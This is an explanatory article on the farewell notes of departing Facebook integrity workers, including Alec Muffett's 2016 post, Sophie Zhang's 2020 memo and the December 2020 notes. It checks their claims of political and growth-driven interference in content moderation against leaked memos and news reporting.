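# Farewell notes by departing Facebook integrity workers as testimony about the company

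## What a badge post is and how the critical ones became public

A badge post is the farewell note that a departing employee of Facebook (Meta since October 2021) publishes on the company's internal network, often with a photo of their staff badge. In 2020, several employees whose job was to reduce hate speech, misinformation or election manipulation wrote in theirs that the company's leadership had overridden, weakened or ignored their recommendations. They wrote the notes for colleagues, but reporters obtained some within days, and others came out in 2021 among the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to the US securities regulator and to Congress. Outsiders have treated the notes as testimony about how Facebook made decisions on speech because the writers had worked on the systems they described and some quoted internal figures.

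*Badge post* (2022) explains that people leaving Meta traditionally post a photo of their badge and some parting thoughts. The writer, who republished the note on a personal website with the confidential parts cut, goes on to give the date of their last working day, express thanks for almost eight years at the company and apologize for being bad at goodbyes. Most badge posts are friendly like this one. They go up on Workplace, the company's internal social network, which New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes as a discussion board much like Facebook itself. Colleagues, who numbered more than 50,000 by the end of 2020, can like a note, share it and argue underneath it.

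### Who did what at Facebook

Integrity staff work to reduce hate speech, incitement, misinformation, fake accounts and similar harms. *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020) reports that Facebook created its integrity team to ensure safety and trust on the platform. It quotes a company spokesperson who dated the "massive investments" in new safety and election teams to the period after 2016. Many integrity staff were engineers, data scientists and designers. They built software to detect rule-breaking posts, measured how much of that material users saw, and proposed changes to ranking, the automated ordering of posts in each user's News Feed. Changing the ranking can reduce a post's audience without deleting the post.

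The Content Policy team, not integrity staff, sets the rules for what users may post and oversees how the company applies them. A separate team, Public Policy, lobbies and manages relations with governments.

Both policy teams reported to Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House who joined Facebook in 2011 and became its global head of public policy in 2014. Benjamin Wofford, who profiled Kaplan for WIRED, told Hendrix (2022), in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World*, that the best analogy he had heard was an oil company in which the department that sets regional gas prices and the department that lobbies politicians report to one person. He also offered a more charitable reading, that anybody in Kaplan's position would have come under suspicion for almost any decision because of how Facebook had set up its reporting lines.

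The chart mattered because integrity staff could not launch what they had built on their own. According to *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo from December 2020, several departments, including Public Policy, reviewed every significant launch in News Feed, news or recommendations. The memo's author wrote that these reviews often focused on how a change would affect politicians and major news sources. Hard cases went to senior executives and sometimes to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

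Wofford gave Hendrix a more detailed account of the same process. He said that after Donald Trump's election in 2016, Kaplan oversaw a policy review called "eat your veggies", in which engineers had to answer questions about the political consequences of their ideas. One project that went through the review was Common Ground, a set of changes meant to reduce partisan hostility on Facebook. The review eliminated most of the ideas that would have had the greatest effect in the United States, and Zuckerberg vetoed or scaled back some of the rest. Conservatives at the company, however, saw the engineers as idealists who thought they could play around with the algorithm while Republicans held Congress and the White House, and believed somebody had to tell them otherwise.

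The December memo came from an employee who was leaving Facebook and arguing for a change, so its description of the process is not neutral. But there is little disagreement about the basic structure. Colleagues accepted that Public Policy had a part in decisions and defended it on the grounds that the team supplied translation, political context and a sense of regulatory risk. Another internal memo, from September 2020, called for a "firewall" around the people who moderate content. Facebook declined to tell the Financial Times what had come of such discussions, according to an article that also ran in The Irish Times as *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*. Kaplan had earlier said that he "consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers", whatever their politics.

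The critical notes came from several parts of this organisation. BuzzFeed News (2020), in *After The US Election, Key People Are Leaving Facebook And Torching The Company In Departure Notes*, described four of the writers: a data scientist on a team for violence and incitement, a member of the policy organisation, a "core" data scientist with more than five years at the company, and Nick Inzucchi, a product designer. Of the four, only Inzucchi belonged to Civic Integrity, the team responsible for elections and political content. Facebook broke up that team in December 2020 and moved its roughly 300 people into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under the vice president Guy Rosen, as The Information reported in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* (2020). A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company would continue its election work and extend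 the civic team's work to other areas.

### Alec Muffett's note of July 2016

Critical badge posts predate the disputes of 2020. An October 2021 WIRED article on the genre dated one of the first to 2016, according to Business Insider's *Facebook employees reportedly use internal farewell messages to criticize the company* (2021). After WIRED's reporter, Steven Levy, contacted Alec Muffett about his July 2016 note, Muffett published the text himself under the title *Before the "Whistleblowers" there were "Goodbye" posts*. He had not kept a copy, so he got one from somebody at Facebook. He removed most colleagues' names and put his later comments in square brackets, so readers can tell them from the original text.

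Muffett was a security engineer in London, not integrity staff, although his wider group also fought spam. He had just led the work on Secret Conversations, Facebook Messenger's end-to-end encrypted mode, in which only the people in a conversation can read it. Much of his note is as fond as any other badge post, with mentions of crumpets and a colleague who taught everyone to lick batteries. He then gives three reasons for leaving.

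The first was about links to Telegram, a rival messaging service. WhatsApp and later Instagram, both owned by Facebook, had stopped making the addresses of Telegram group chats tappable. Muffett contrasted this with the spam fighters' working rule, which was to take down posts that came from fake or stolen accounts or were illegal, harmful or against the terms of service, and otherwise leave people alone. A teenager sending friends a Telegram link had done none of these things. He granted that the move made "fabulous business sense", but it bothered him that the company had, for the first time that he knew of, degraded legitimate posts because they helped a competitor.

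His second reason was China, where Facebook wanted to operate and the state would require censorship. Muffett quoted a June 2016 post by the executive Andrew Bosworth, who had argued that connecting people justified both the company's questionable growth practices and "the work we will likely have to do in China some day". Muffett saw this as a plain case of the end justifying the means. He also doubted the end itself, questioning how much better off Chinese users would be if Facebook connected them to the world and then censored the connection.

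The third reason is the most technical, and it is the best-supported part of the note because Muffett had read the code. Facebook's spam system looked for clusters of similar messages or images, especially when different people posted them from the same or nearby network addresses. Reviewers examined a cluster, and if they judged it to be spam, the system hid it. An experimental feature added a marker to individual accounts based on the person's presumed nationality. When people with the marker produced a cluster, the system could send it to outside reviewers, and if they rejected it, everyone else with the marker stopped seeing it. Ordinary geographic blocking depends on where a user appears to be, but this feature would have applied to a Chinese citizen's account even abroad. Muffett concluded that the feature could serve state censorship and appeared to be meant for it.

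That last step is an inference. He himself called the China section speculative and the whole post his "subjective interpretation". That November, The New York Times reported on a censorship tool built with China in mind, which supports his account of the tool's existence and likely purpose.

Muffett feared that Facebook would suppress too much, while the integrity staff who left four years later, in 2020, thought it suppressed too little. Both objected that a commercial or political interest had displaced the rule that employees believed they were applying.

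Muffett asked colleagues to stay and fix the problem rather than walk out. He said he was leaving because employee retention was the only metric he could move. He told readers not to leak the post and promised to help get any leaker fired if he could. The post drew more than 1,100 likes and 130 comments.

In *My interview with Steven Levy of Wired*, Muffett says that his note was "quite a big part" of stopping Project Aldrin, the semi-secret effort to get Facebook into China. People later told him that the Aldrin team had suddenly found it hard to get help from other engineers, and he recalls hearing that Zuckerberg faced questions about the project at staff meetings for the next two weeks. He gives more of the credit to Trump, whose presidency soured relations with China. Under the published interview, a commenter whom Muffett took to be speaking from personal experience denied the story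 about the Aldrin team. Muffett replied that several sources had told him they withheld help or declined to join, but conceded that this might not have mattered much in such a large company. Given only second-hand testimony and a one-line denial, the safest conclusion is that the note caused an internal argument and that its effect on the project is unknown.

He is on firmer ground about what happened to the text. Facebook left it up. Five years later engineers could still read it on Workplace, Haugen included, and Muffett thinks this speaks well of the company's internal culture, since another employer might have deleted it. He was unhappy that Haugen had leaked it against his express wishes. His worry was less about privacy than about the use people would make of it: he believed that the campaign around her disclosures would help governments that wanted to weaken encryption, the very thing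 he had spent his last eighteen months at Facebook building. (He later added that Haugen had disowned a newspaper report casting her as an opponent of encryption.)

### From Workplace to the public

The 2020 notes first became public through leaks to BuzzFeed News, which published quotations and summaries rather than whole documents. The authors took little part in the coverage. Two of the four people in the December article declined to speak to the reporters, and three asked them to withhold their names for fear of reprisal. One of the four, the data scientist on violence and incitement, had put the note in a Google document for extra security, specifically to keep it from BuzzFeed News. An internal moderator flagged it for containing confidential information and asked the author to take it off Google's tools, but the reporters still obtained it. After publication, they removed one person's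 name from the article at that person's request.

Haugen's disclosures brought out far more. She had worked in Civic Integrity, and at first gave documents only to the Wall Street Journal, which began its series in September 2021. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she then extended access to seventeen American news outlets and others in Europe, and these outlets agreed to start publishing on 25 October. They worked from the version her lawyers had prepared for Congress. The material included photographs of badge posts, according to Business Insider's *'Increasingly gaslit'*, which quotes a four-year integrity employee's farewell note.

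Her lawyers removed the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees, according to the Associated Press article *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (Los Angeles Times, 2021). This protects people who never chose to speak in public. But readers then have to infer a writer's team and seniority from the note itself, and they may not be able to tell whether the same person wrote more than one of the unnamed notes.

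For some months only journalists, regulators and members of Congress could read the papers. One member of the press consortium argued in Nieman Lab (2021) that a few dozen reporters should not be the gatekeepers and that careful redaction would make a public release possible. Gizmodo, a technology news site, worked with a review panel of academics and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union to publish a first batch of 28 documents in April 2022, and kept adding more until June 2023. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put the whole cache at more than 1,300 documents. The batches in their changelog add up to 180, or roughly one in seven. Gizmodo withheld private details about junior employees and users, and anything that might help people evade Facebook's work against sex trafficking, disinformation or voter manipulation. It sorted the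 published documents by subject, such as elections, ranking and climate. There is no heading for farewell notes, and none of the listed titles identifies one.

The larger public collection is FBarchive, at Harvard. In November 2021, the university's Public Interest Tech Lab, led by the technology professor Latanya Sweeney, received more than 800 documents of Haugen material from an anonymous sender, in about 20,000 images. (Gizmodo's higher figure may reflect a different counting method or a fuller set.) The lab opened the archive to the public on 18 October 2023, with a search bar, a glossary of company jargon and free accounts for anyone who registers, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Introducing FBarchive*. Sweeney's team redacted the names of people who could expect privacy, such as a software engineer outside top management, but kept those of senior executives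 and politicians. A critical badge post in the archive may therefore include the name of the executive it criticizes but not that of its author.

It is uncertain whether FBarchive is still open in 2026. The lab's platform, MyDataCan, lists it among its featured apps on a page with a copyright line that runs to 2025, but new readers may no longer be able to get access.

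## What the departing staff wrote in 2020

Reporters have published enough of seven farewell notes from 2020 to show who the writers were, what they objected to and what evidence they had. One note is from August, one from September, one from November and four from December, the month after the US presidential election.

### August to November

The August note came from an integrity researcher who studied polarization. In July 2019 she had set up a test account for Carol Smith, an invented "conservative mom" in North Carolina, and had it follow Fox News and the television company Sinclair Broadcasting. Within days, according to *Internal alarm, public shrugs* (Mac and Frenkel, 2021), Facebook was recommending pages and groups about QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump is fighting a secret ring of Democratic pedophiles. After three weeks she found little in Carol's feed except misleading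 and polarizing material. She later repeated the exercise with a left-leaning account.

She left the same month Facebook cracked down on QAnon, citing the company's slowness as one reason. "We've known for over a year now", she wrote, that recommendations could lead people to conspiracy theories very quickly, and in the meantime QAnon had gained its own congressional candidates. She accused Facebook of "knowingly exposing users to risks of integrity harms".

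*Joel Kaplan’s Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes her broader warning that integrity teams faced "increasing barriers to building safeguards", even when strong research supported a proposal. She wrote that promising ideas were "prematurely stifled or severely constrained", often because of "fears of public and policy stakeholder responses". CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* reports that "key decision makers" were responsible and that this had happened on multiple occasions.

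The test account supports the first half of this better than the second. Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone pointed out that it was a single hypothetical user, though he also said the study helped inform the decision to remove QAnon. The account still proves that somebody inside the company had documented the problem thirteen months before she left. It doesn't show why the response took so long, and the only evidence that fear of the reaction was often the cause is her word.

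Sophie Zhang's September memo is about other countries and describes far more cases. Zhang was a data scientist on a team that dealt with fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and followers from bots or from people running many accounts. Facebook fired her after nearly three years, and she posted the memo on her last day. BuzzFeed News put its length at 6,600 words, while *Facebook whistleblower*, an Associated Press interview by Ortutay (2021), gives 7,800.

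Zhang's team worked mostly on spam. She looked for political manipulation in her spare time, with her managers' knowledge, by checking where fake activity overlapped with political targets. Six months into the job, she found thousands of fake accounts and pages boosting Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras. An administrator of the president's own page was running hundreds of them without trying to hide it. Facebook's local policy staff confirmed that Hernández's marketing team had openly admitted to organizing the activity.

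Zhang told Ortutay that essentially everyone agreed the activity was bad. But they could not agree on whose job it was to deal with it. Facebook took almost a year to remove the network, which it did in July 2019. Within two weeks, the operators had returned with a similar number of accounts. Zhang made one last sweep for them on the day she left.

Zhang found that Azerbaijan's ruling party was using thousands of fake accounts and pages to harass the opposition. The party's district branches controlled many of them directly. The people running them worked nine to six, Monday to Friday, and produced millions of comments. Facebook started looking into the operation about a year after Zhang reported it. Katy Pearce, who studies Azerbaijani social media at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that her own experience matched Zhang's accusation that the company "didn't care enough to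 stop them."

The memo also covers Brazil, Spain, Ukraine and India, among other countries. Zhang worked through illness to take down a network of more than a thousand actors trying to influence the February 2020 local election in Delhi. Facebook never told the public about the network.

Much of the memo, though, is about power she thought nobody in her position should have had. She chose which cases to investigate and which to push, and she wrote that she had "personally made decisions that affected national presidents without oversight". A manager called her, as a compliment, the "part-time dictator" of the world outside the West. In Bolivia she found fake activity supporting the opposition's presidential candidate in 2019 and set it aside because she had too much other work. Months later the president resigned and dozens of people died in mass protests. She made the same choice in Ecuador,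 where the fake accounts favored the government.

"I know that I have blood on my hands by now," she wrote. The sentence expresses guilt more than it claims that she caused deaths. She had no evidence connecting the fake accounts in Bolivia to the deaths, and she thought that each of her decisions had probably made only a small difference. Her account is much stronger evidence that Facebook left choices like these to one junior data scientist working on the side.

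In her experience, press coverage moved a case up the queue. At a 2020 summit she heard directly that anything in the New York Times or Washington Post would get higher priority. A leader in her organisation had also told her that her civic work was not having an impact, reasoning that a meaningful problem would already have become a "press fire".

Zhang's managers eventually ordered her to drop the civic work or lose her job. She told Ortutay that she was underperforming, since protecting elections was never her official role. She turned down the company's offer of $64,000 in severance because she would have had to sign a nondisparagement agreement, and she wanted to be free to speak to her colleagues. She also offered to stay on through the US election as an unpaid volunteer.

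Zhang did not want the memo to leave the company, partly because she worried about disrupting the election work and partly for her own safety. She told Popovich (2021), in *I tried doing everything I could within the system*, that Facebook deleted the memo from Workplace within hours and restored it the following week after an uproar among employees. Facebook said publicly that it had specialized teams for this work and had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake activity. According to Ortutay, the company did not dispute her facts but played down their importance.

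The November note, which is shorter in its published form, came from an employee inside the policy organisation, so the criticism did not come only from engineers and researchers whose projects the policy teams had held up. The employee wrote that right-leaning US accounts were "far more likely than others to engage in hate speech and violence incitement" and to spread misinformation. The employee added that conservative and very conservative users had shared over seven times as much misinformation in a given period as moderate and liberal users.

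The writer supported that figure with a link to a news article about a recent study, so it was not inside knowledge. The ratio also depends heavily on how the researchers defined misinformation and how many users they put in each group. But the claim matters for everything the other writers said about politics. If it is true, a neutral rule against misinformation will be enforced against conservatives more often, and an uneven result does not by itself prove bias.

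### The December notes

Nick Inzucchi, the Civic Integrity product designer, left around the beginning of December. "AI will not save us," he wrote. Facebook relied heavily on software to find rule-breaking posts, and publicly emphasized how much the software caught before any user complained. Inzucchi thought the vision behind this work was of "perfect, fair, omniscient robots owned by Mark Zuckerberg" overseeing all human conversation. He called it a dystopia so familiar that his colleagues hardly noticed it.

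Business Insider's *A departing Facebook employee said 'omniscient robots owned by Mark Zuckerberg' won't ...* reports that he proposed bringing in more "radical humanists" to question these assumptions, explain "why life can't be sanitized" and resist further attempts to centralize power. The published parts of his note contain no figures. His argument was about the goal, so a better detection rate would not have addressed it.

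A data scientist who had spent two years on the violence and incitement team left the following week. This writer did use figures, including an estimate that Facebook deleted under 5% of the hate speech on the platform. They thought automation in its current form would not solve most of the company's integrity problems. Their main accusation was that Facebook had a "very apparent interest in propping up actors who are fanning the flames" that the team was trying to put out.

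A departing data scientist's note drew on an internal tool called the Hate Bait dashboard, which tracks pages and groups whose content leads to hateful interactions. The note listed the ten US pages with the largest concentrated volume of comments that probably broke the hate speech rules over the previous fourteen days. BuzzFeed News reported that all ten belonged to conservative outlets or personalities, including Breitbart News, Fox News, the Daily Caller, Ben Shapiro and Trump, whose campaign and main pages both appeared. The note also included comments on a Breitbart post about Nancy Pelosi's support for transgender athletes, some of which called for people to assault or kill trans people. The data scientist called the post "completely average" for the listed pages and wrote that each put out dozens or hundreds like it a day, "and we reward them fantastically for it".

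The list supports the claim that the worst comment sections in the country were under pages that Facebook's own systems were distributing widely, and that staff could see which pages these were. It does not prove that Breitbart broke the rules, because it measures readers' comments rather than the pages' own posts, and a ranking by volume tends to pick out pages with very large followings.

The data scientist then argued that the team's victories were small. One colleague had found a way to prevent another 500,000 views a day of English-language hate content in the United States, which was a good result by the team's standards. In May, Trump had responded to the protests over the police killing of George Floyd with a post that included "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", and Facebook had left it up. The note claimed that this one post got "orders of magnitude" more views than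 the team prevented in a day.

Taken literally, "orders of magnitude" means at least a hundred times as many, so the team would have needed a hundred days or more to prevent as many views as the post received. But the comparison is between the post's total views and the views the team prevented in a single day, and the team prevents more every day. The comparison also depends on the post being incitement, which leadership had declined to accept. The writer went further and saw a "straight line" from the post to the shootings at later protests, but nothing in the published passages supports that claim.

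Yet the same note has more praise for Facebook than most. The data scientist credited improved real-time monitoring with preventing several events that might have turned out like the one in Kenosha, Wisconsin, where a shooting that killed two protesters coincided with a militia event organized on Facebook. They also believed that dozens of emergency measures had kept violence and incitement down around the election. After the vote, daily user reports of such content peaked at about 50,000, compared with a peak of more than 125,000 during the Floyd protests. This is weak evidence at best that the measures worked, because the two periods differed in many other ways. BuzzFeed News had also reported that an internal measure of violence and incitement trends rose 45% in five days after the election.

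The data scientist's parting advice was to "hire more people", arguing that Facebook could afford to double the integrity organisation and could then look beyond the United States and English.

The core data scientist, who had been at Facebook for more than five years, left in the same week. Business Insider quotes a December note that WIRED had seen, and its wording overlaps so closely with the note in BuzzFeed News that the two are almost certainly the same text. The writer did not expect to find "a job as good as this one" again but could not stay in good conscience, and gave three numbered reasons: Facebook was probably having a net negative influence on politics in Western countries, its leadership was not making a "good-faith effort to fix this", and the writer did not think they could improve things much by staying.

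The writer supported the first reason with a randomized trial in which researchers paid people to stop using Facebook, and the second with personal experience. They had watched a dozen proposals for scoring the "objective quality" of News Feed posts end up "diluted or killed" because the proposals would have affected one side of US politics, usually conservatives, more than the other. They added that the company routinely considered politics in content policy decisions to avoid antagonizing powerful people. The internal memo *Political Influences on Content Policy*, from the same month, makes this case at greater length. The writer also thought that Facebook behaved much worse than other social media companies.

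The last of the seven notes came from an integrity employee with four years at the company. Business Insider dates it to December 2020 without giving a day. The employee wrote that Facebook released risky features for the sake of growth, and that decision makers vetoed proposals to reverse the risk because they saw them as "growth-negative". Changes that served both safety and growth were, by this account, hard to find. "Social media is flammable," the employee wrote, and a company that does not plan for fire is "probably adding kindling". The employee described integrity teams as facing "Sisyphean headwinds" and feeling "increasingly gaslit", and reported being burned out and suspecting that others were too. No vetoed project is named in the quoted passages, so this note is the hardest of the seven to check.

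### What they blamed

Political caution is the most common complaint. The August researcher and the core data scientist both describe staff developing a proposal and people above them cutting it back because of who might object. The data scientist on violence and incitement thought the company was protecting the worst offenders.

Much of this depends on why leaders killed the dozen quality proposals. They may have been afraid of Republicans. They may also have honestly doubted the measures, since "objective quality" is hard to define and a score that marks down one side's publishers more could be biased. But if conservatives really did share several times as much misinformation, as the policy employee claimed, a good measure would have had the same effect. To tell the two motives apart, one would need to know whether leaders asked for a better measure or just dropped the subject. A dozen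 failures make honest doubt harder to believe, although a dozen weak ideas in five years would not be remarkable at a company of that size.

Only the four-year employee put growth first among the causes. Growth and politics are difficult to separate, because a page that provokes thousands of angry comments increases activity on the platform and is also politically risky to restrain. Two people could see a proposal rejected in the same meeting and explain the rejection differently. But the two causes would need different remedies. Keeping lobbyists out of moderation decisions would not help a proposal that failed because it made people use Facebook less.

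The complaint about too few staff comes mostly from Zhang, along with the advice to double the integrity organisation. More investigators would probably have shortened the year Facebook took to act in Honduras, where colleagues agreed on the problem but nobody was responsible for it. They would not have changed the outcome for Trump's post, which everybody at Facebook knew about. Zhang became less sure over time that staffing was the explanation. When she asked for more help, she was told that "human resources are limited", and she told Ortutay in 2021 that she had believed this for a while. In retrospect she thought that a company that took the problem seriously would have worked harder to keep its integrity staff, and would not have fired her.

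Inzucchi and the data scientist who worked on violence and incitement both criticized automation, but for different reasons. The data scientist thought the software was not good enough and wanted more people to make up for it. Inzucchi would have objected even to software that worked perfectly, because it would put one company in charge of everyone's conversations. His concern was closer to that of Zhang, who was frightened by how much control Facebook had given her over other countries' politics.

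The departing staff disagreed most sharply about motive. Zhang wrote her memo partly to argue against the idea that malicious people ran Facebook. "Many of our actions are slapdash and haphazard accidents," she wrote. She gave a small example from 2019, when Facebook blocked users from naming the whistleblower whose Ukraine complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, but forgot about hashtags until she stepped in. The core data scientist denied that leadership was acting in good faith.

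Both may have been right about what they saw. Zhang worked on countries that senior people rarely thought about, where the usual failure was neglect. The core data scientist was writing about News Feed and US politics, where executives reviewed the decisions and made them on purpose. Zhang's view had also hardened by July 2021, when she told Popovich that the people who decided what to take down also had to stay on good terms with the powerful. She blamed the leadership and still did not blame individual employees, who had enough work already and listened to their managers.

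The writers also gave their colleagues different ideas about what to do next. Zhang, like Muffett in 2016, urged them to stay and fix the company from within, and to find others who shared their values so they would not have to do it alone. The core data scientist had concluded that staying would not help. Another departing employee, whose undated note Business Insider quotes in a single sentence, had "nothing but respect" for the people in integrity but was "unsure that FB should exist".

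## Checking the notes against records, statistics and experiments

The December 2020 memo *Political Influences on Content Policy* is the longest written case that leadership overrode integrity staff for political reasons. Unlike most of the farewell notes, it lists specific decisions, and it links many of them to internal tasks and discussions. Outsiders can't open the links, but they can compare several of the decisions with other reporting.

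### Decisions in the memo

According to the memo, a set of changes to group recommendations was vetoed in July 2020 "explicitly on the basis of potentially upsetting political actors". The author quoted the objection that some political pages and groups would notice their distribution drop and would probably accuse Facebook of bias and "shadow-banning" (quietly hiding their posts) during the election campaign.

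A February 2021 BuzzFeed News investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *Did Facebook Change Its Rules to Placate the Right?*, put it more mildly, accusing the policy team of "briefly blocking" a proposal to stop recommending political groups. If this was the same proposal, both descriptions can be right. Fox Business' *Facebook halts recommendations on political groups* (2020) reported three days before the election that Facebook had stopped recommending such groups, so the veto would have held for about three months. Integrity staff therefore got the measure they wanted, but late, and Facebook planned to undo it after the vote.

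Even that version did not stop all recommendations of political groups. Using data from a paid panel of Facebook users, The Markup found in January 2021 that Facebook was still recommending such groups, including some whose members advocated storming the Capitol. *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) later explained why, drawing on internal logs. Facebook's software classified groups as political based on their last seven days of content, so a group that spent a week on other subjects dropped off the list and could be recommended again. This turnover accounted for almost 90% of the political recommendations that Facebook counted while investigating. Nobody had to veto anything for this to happen, and it looks more like the carelessness Zhang described than political interference.

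The memo's author also accused Public Policy of shielding conservative publishers from penalties for misinformation. According to NBC Bay Area, Facebook's rules made a page a repeat offender if it received two strikes from fact-checkers within 90 days, which could reduce its reach and temporarily stop it from advertising. Employees who worked with publishers could log a complaint about a rating as an "escalation", which senior leaders often decided within 24 hours. The memo's author wrote that in early 2020 Public Policy escalated several repeat-offender penalties, mostly for large conservative publishers such as Breitbart, Charlie Kirk, Diamond and Silk, and PragerU. In one escalation, the publisher was described as "extremely sensitive" and as having already complained publicly about bias.

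NBC's reporters reviewed leaked discussions about the same four publishers and concluded that Facebook had relaxed its rules for them. Engadget's *Facebook allegedly went soft on Trump allies who violated rules* relays a similar Washington Post report, in which insiders said Facebook removed a strike against Donald Trump Jr. on Instagram because it feared a backlash. According to The Irish Times, Kaplan has said there was never a whitelist exempting publishers from the misinformation rules. That could be true even if these reports are accurate, because leaders can grant exemptions one at a time without a list.

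The lopsided pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because conservative publishers may have received more strikes and so had more penalties to appeal. The memo also gives no count of liberal publishers who asked for help and failed to get it. The "extremely sensitive" remark is better evidence, because an employee wrote it to influence a decision and gave the publisher's likely reaction as a reason.

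The memo's most detailed case dates from 2019. The anti-abortion page Live Action posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. A fact-checking group, Health Feedback, rated the claim false, and Facebook labelled the video. Live Action objected, and Republican senators complained to Facebook. Facebook then complained to the fact-checkers' network that the people who did the check had ties to advocacy groups. It also reclassified the video as ineligible for fact-checking under a new draft policy that, as far as the memo's author knew, it never released. The network investigated and upheld the rating, but found that the fact-checkers should have disclosed their ties.

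So Facebook had a real procedural complaint. But it kept the exemption after the investigation had gone against it on the substance, and the memo's author thought the exemption was still in force more than a year later. (The Irish Times describes the video as taken down and then reinstated. The memo mentions only a label.)

Of these cases, only the one from India includes a partial admission by the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's head of public policy in India had opposed applying the "dangerous individual" designation to a politician who posted hate speech. A company spokesman acknowledged that she had raised concerns about the political fallout but said that her opposition wasn't the only factor.

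The memo is still not independent evidence for the farewell notes. Its author was also leaving Facebook, and it shares wording with the December notes. It also quotes the August researcher's note as evidence, including her statement that she had seen working safeguards rolled back. Treating the memo as confirmation of those notes therefore counts some of the same testimony twice. The memo is most useful for its quotations from other employees, who were writing to settle a decision rather than to explain a resignation.

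### Evidence from other people

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), published on 24 November, before the December notes, described two proposals that policy executives had blocked or narrowed. One, "correct the record", would have notified users who had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared Covid-19 misinformation. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed extending it beyond Covid-19 because the notices would have gone disproportionately to people who shared false stories from right-wing sites.

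The other was software to find and demote "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract many hateful comments. Facebook applied it to groups but not to pages, and two people said this was because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. The departing data scientist's list of ten conservative pages, drawn from the Hate Bait dashboard, shows the kind of page it would have affected.

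Rosen disputed both accounts. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than hoped, and that demoting pages for hate bait could punish publishers for what their followers wrote or let opponents get a page demoted by spamming it with abuse. His objection to demoting pages is a good one, but it would also apply to groups unless pages are much easier to sabotage. The reporters' sources were anonymous, and some may later have written farewell notes.

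The same article describes a case that counts against the departing staff's account. After the election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for publishers. Mainstream outlets gained visibility, and partisan pages on both sides, including Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, lost it. The core data scientist had complained that a dozen quality measures were "diluted or killed", but here leadership used one even though it hurt a powerful conservative publisher. Leadership used it only as an emergency measure, and Rosen said there had never been a plan to keep it.

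Anchorage Daily News provides evidence from before the notes and from higher up in the company. In December 2016, Facebook employees had found dozens of pages that had spread false news before the election, nearly all of them foreign, run for profit and right-leaning. Kaplan objected on a videoconference: "We can't remove all of it because it will disproportionately affect conservatives". BuzzFeed's 2021 investigation, which drew on interviews with 14 current and former employees, reports that in 2019 Zuckerberg himself overruled internal experts who wanted to remove praise of the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones along with Jones's own accounts. One person who had worked on policy said that Zuckerberg "didn't like the punishment, so he changed the rules".

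The written record is stronger for the claim that growth mattered more than safety. Facebook had asked users which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained software to predict the answers. Demoting the bad posts worked, but people opened Facebook less often. In a summary quoted by Roose and colleagues, the team called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Because of that drop, the team tried a weaker demotion on a larger set of posts. Users saw more objectionable material than in the first test but used Facebook as much as before, and the company approved this version.

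An April 2020 memo attributes a similar preference to Zuckerberg. According to CBS News, a researcher told colleagues in the memo that he did not want to go ahead with parts of a plan to reduce bad content in News Feed "if there was material tradeoff" with engagement. The measure of engagement was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which The Wall Street Journal (2021) describes as the basis of an earlier overhaul of the News Feed algorithm. Brian Boland, a former executive who had left over concerns about polarization, called the memo "a perfect, straightforward example" of growth taking priority over safety.

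That reading is a little too strong. The memo is a second-hand summary, and Zuckerberg's condition applied to only part of the plan. Another internal Facebook document shows that the company had already stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how widely they were likely to be reshared. Staff wanted to extend this change to all posts, partly because the software that recognised civic content worked poorly in many countries at risk of violence. So leadership would accept some loss of engagement, but it wanted to limit where that loss occurred.

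The employee who wrote the December memo posted a technical note the same week that suggests how this affected the work. The employee thought teams were disguising their intentions because it was hard to get approval for stronger demotions of harmful posts. In this account, teams proposed changes in the name of user value, then chose between them by how much harm they reduced. A colleague's simpler explanation was that Facebook could not just strengthen the demotions because its detection of misinformation was "awful".

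The Wall Street Journal reporters who read many of the internal discussions wrote, in a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Working the refs works* (2021), that the documents didn't show whether bias influenced Facebook's decisions overall, and that senior employees often restrained agitation from junior ones. They also found management so anxious to avoid charges of bias that it regularly put political considerations at the center of its decisions. This finding, together with the 2016 remark, the July objection and Zuckerberg's own interventions, makes it hard to doubt that politics and engagement changed outcomes, though how often they did is much less certain.

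### The case for Public Policy's role, and the proposal to separate the teams

Some colleagues defended Public Policy's part in decisions. The memo's author replied that an independent team could supply the translation and political context, and that Public Policy could give advice and explain decisions to politicians without making them. According to the memo, advertising policy already kept enforcement separate.

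A colleague raised a more basic objection in a comment under the memo. The colleague wrote that people on the left and the right were pushing Facebook to remove more and more, and that the author was ignoring freedom of expression and treating fact-checkers as if they had no politics. The colleague also saw a contradiction in criticizing executives for intervening while wanting the company to be more opinionated. The author conceded that the tradeoff was hard and that the argument was perhaps not "fully-coherent", but thought a company could be opinionated without being partisan, as some newspapers are.

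The objection is a serious argument against stricter rules but a weaker defense of exemptions, because someone who wants Facebook to remove less could still want it to apply the same rules to Breitbart as to everyone else.

Another colleague worried that following the author's recommendations could hasten the company's demise and end all the good Facebook did. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping the lobbyists involved. In making it, the colleague also accepted the author's description of what the lobbyists were doing.

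According to BuzzFeed, four of the employees who left after the November 2020 election asked in their farewell posts that the people who write and apply Facebook's rules stop reporting to the people who lobby governments. Business Insider reports that Twitter similarly kept a firewall between its moderation and policy teams, and that the equivalent teams at Google reported to different executives. In June 2020 Fidji Simo, then head of the Facebook app, had told employees that the company was working on a small internal oversight board, which would have been a more modest change.

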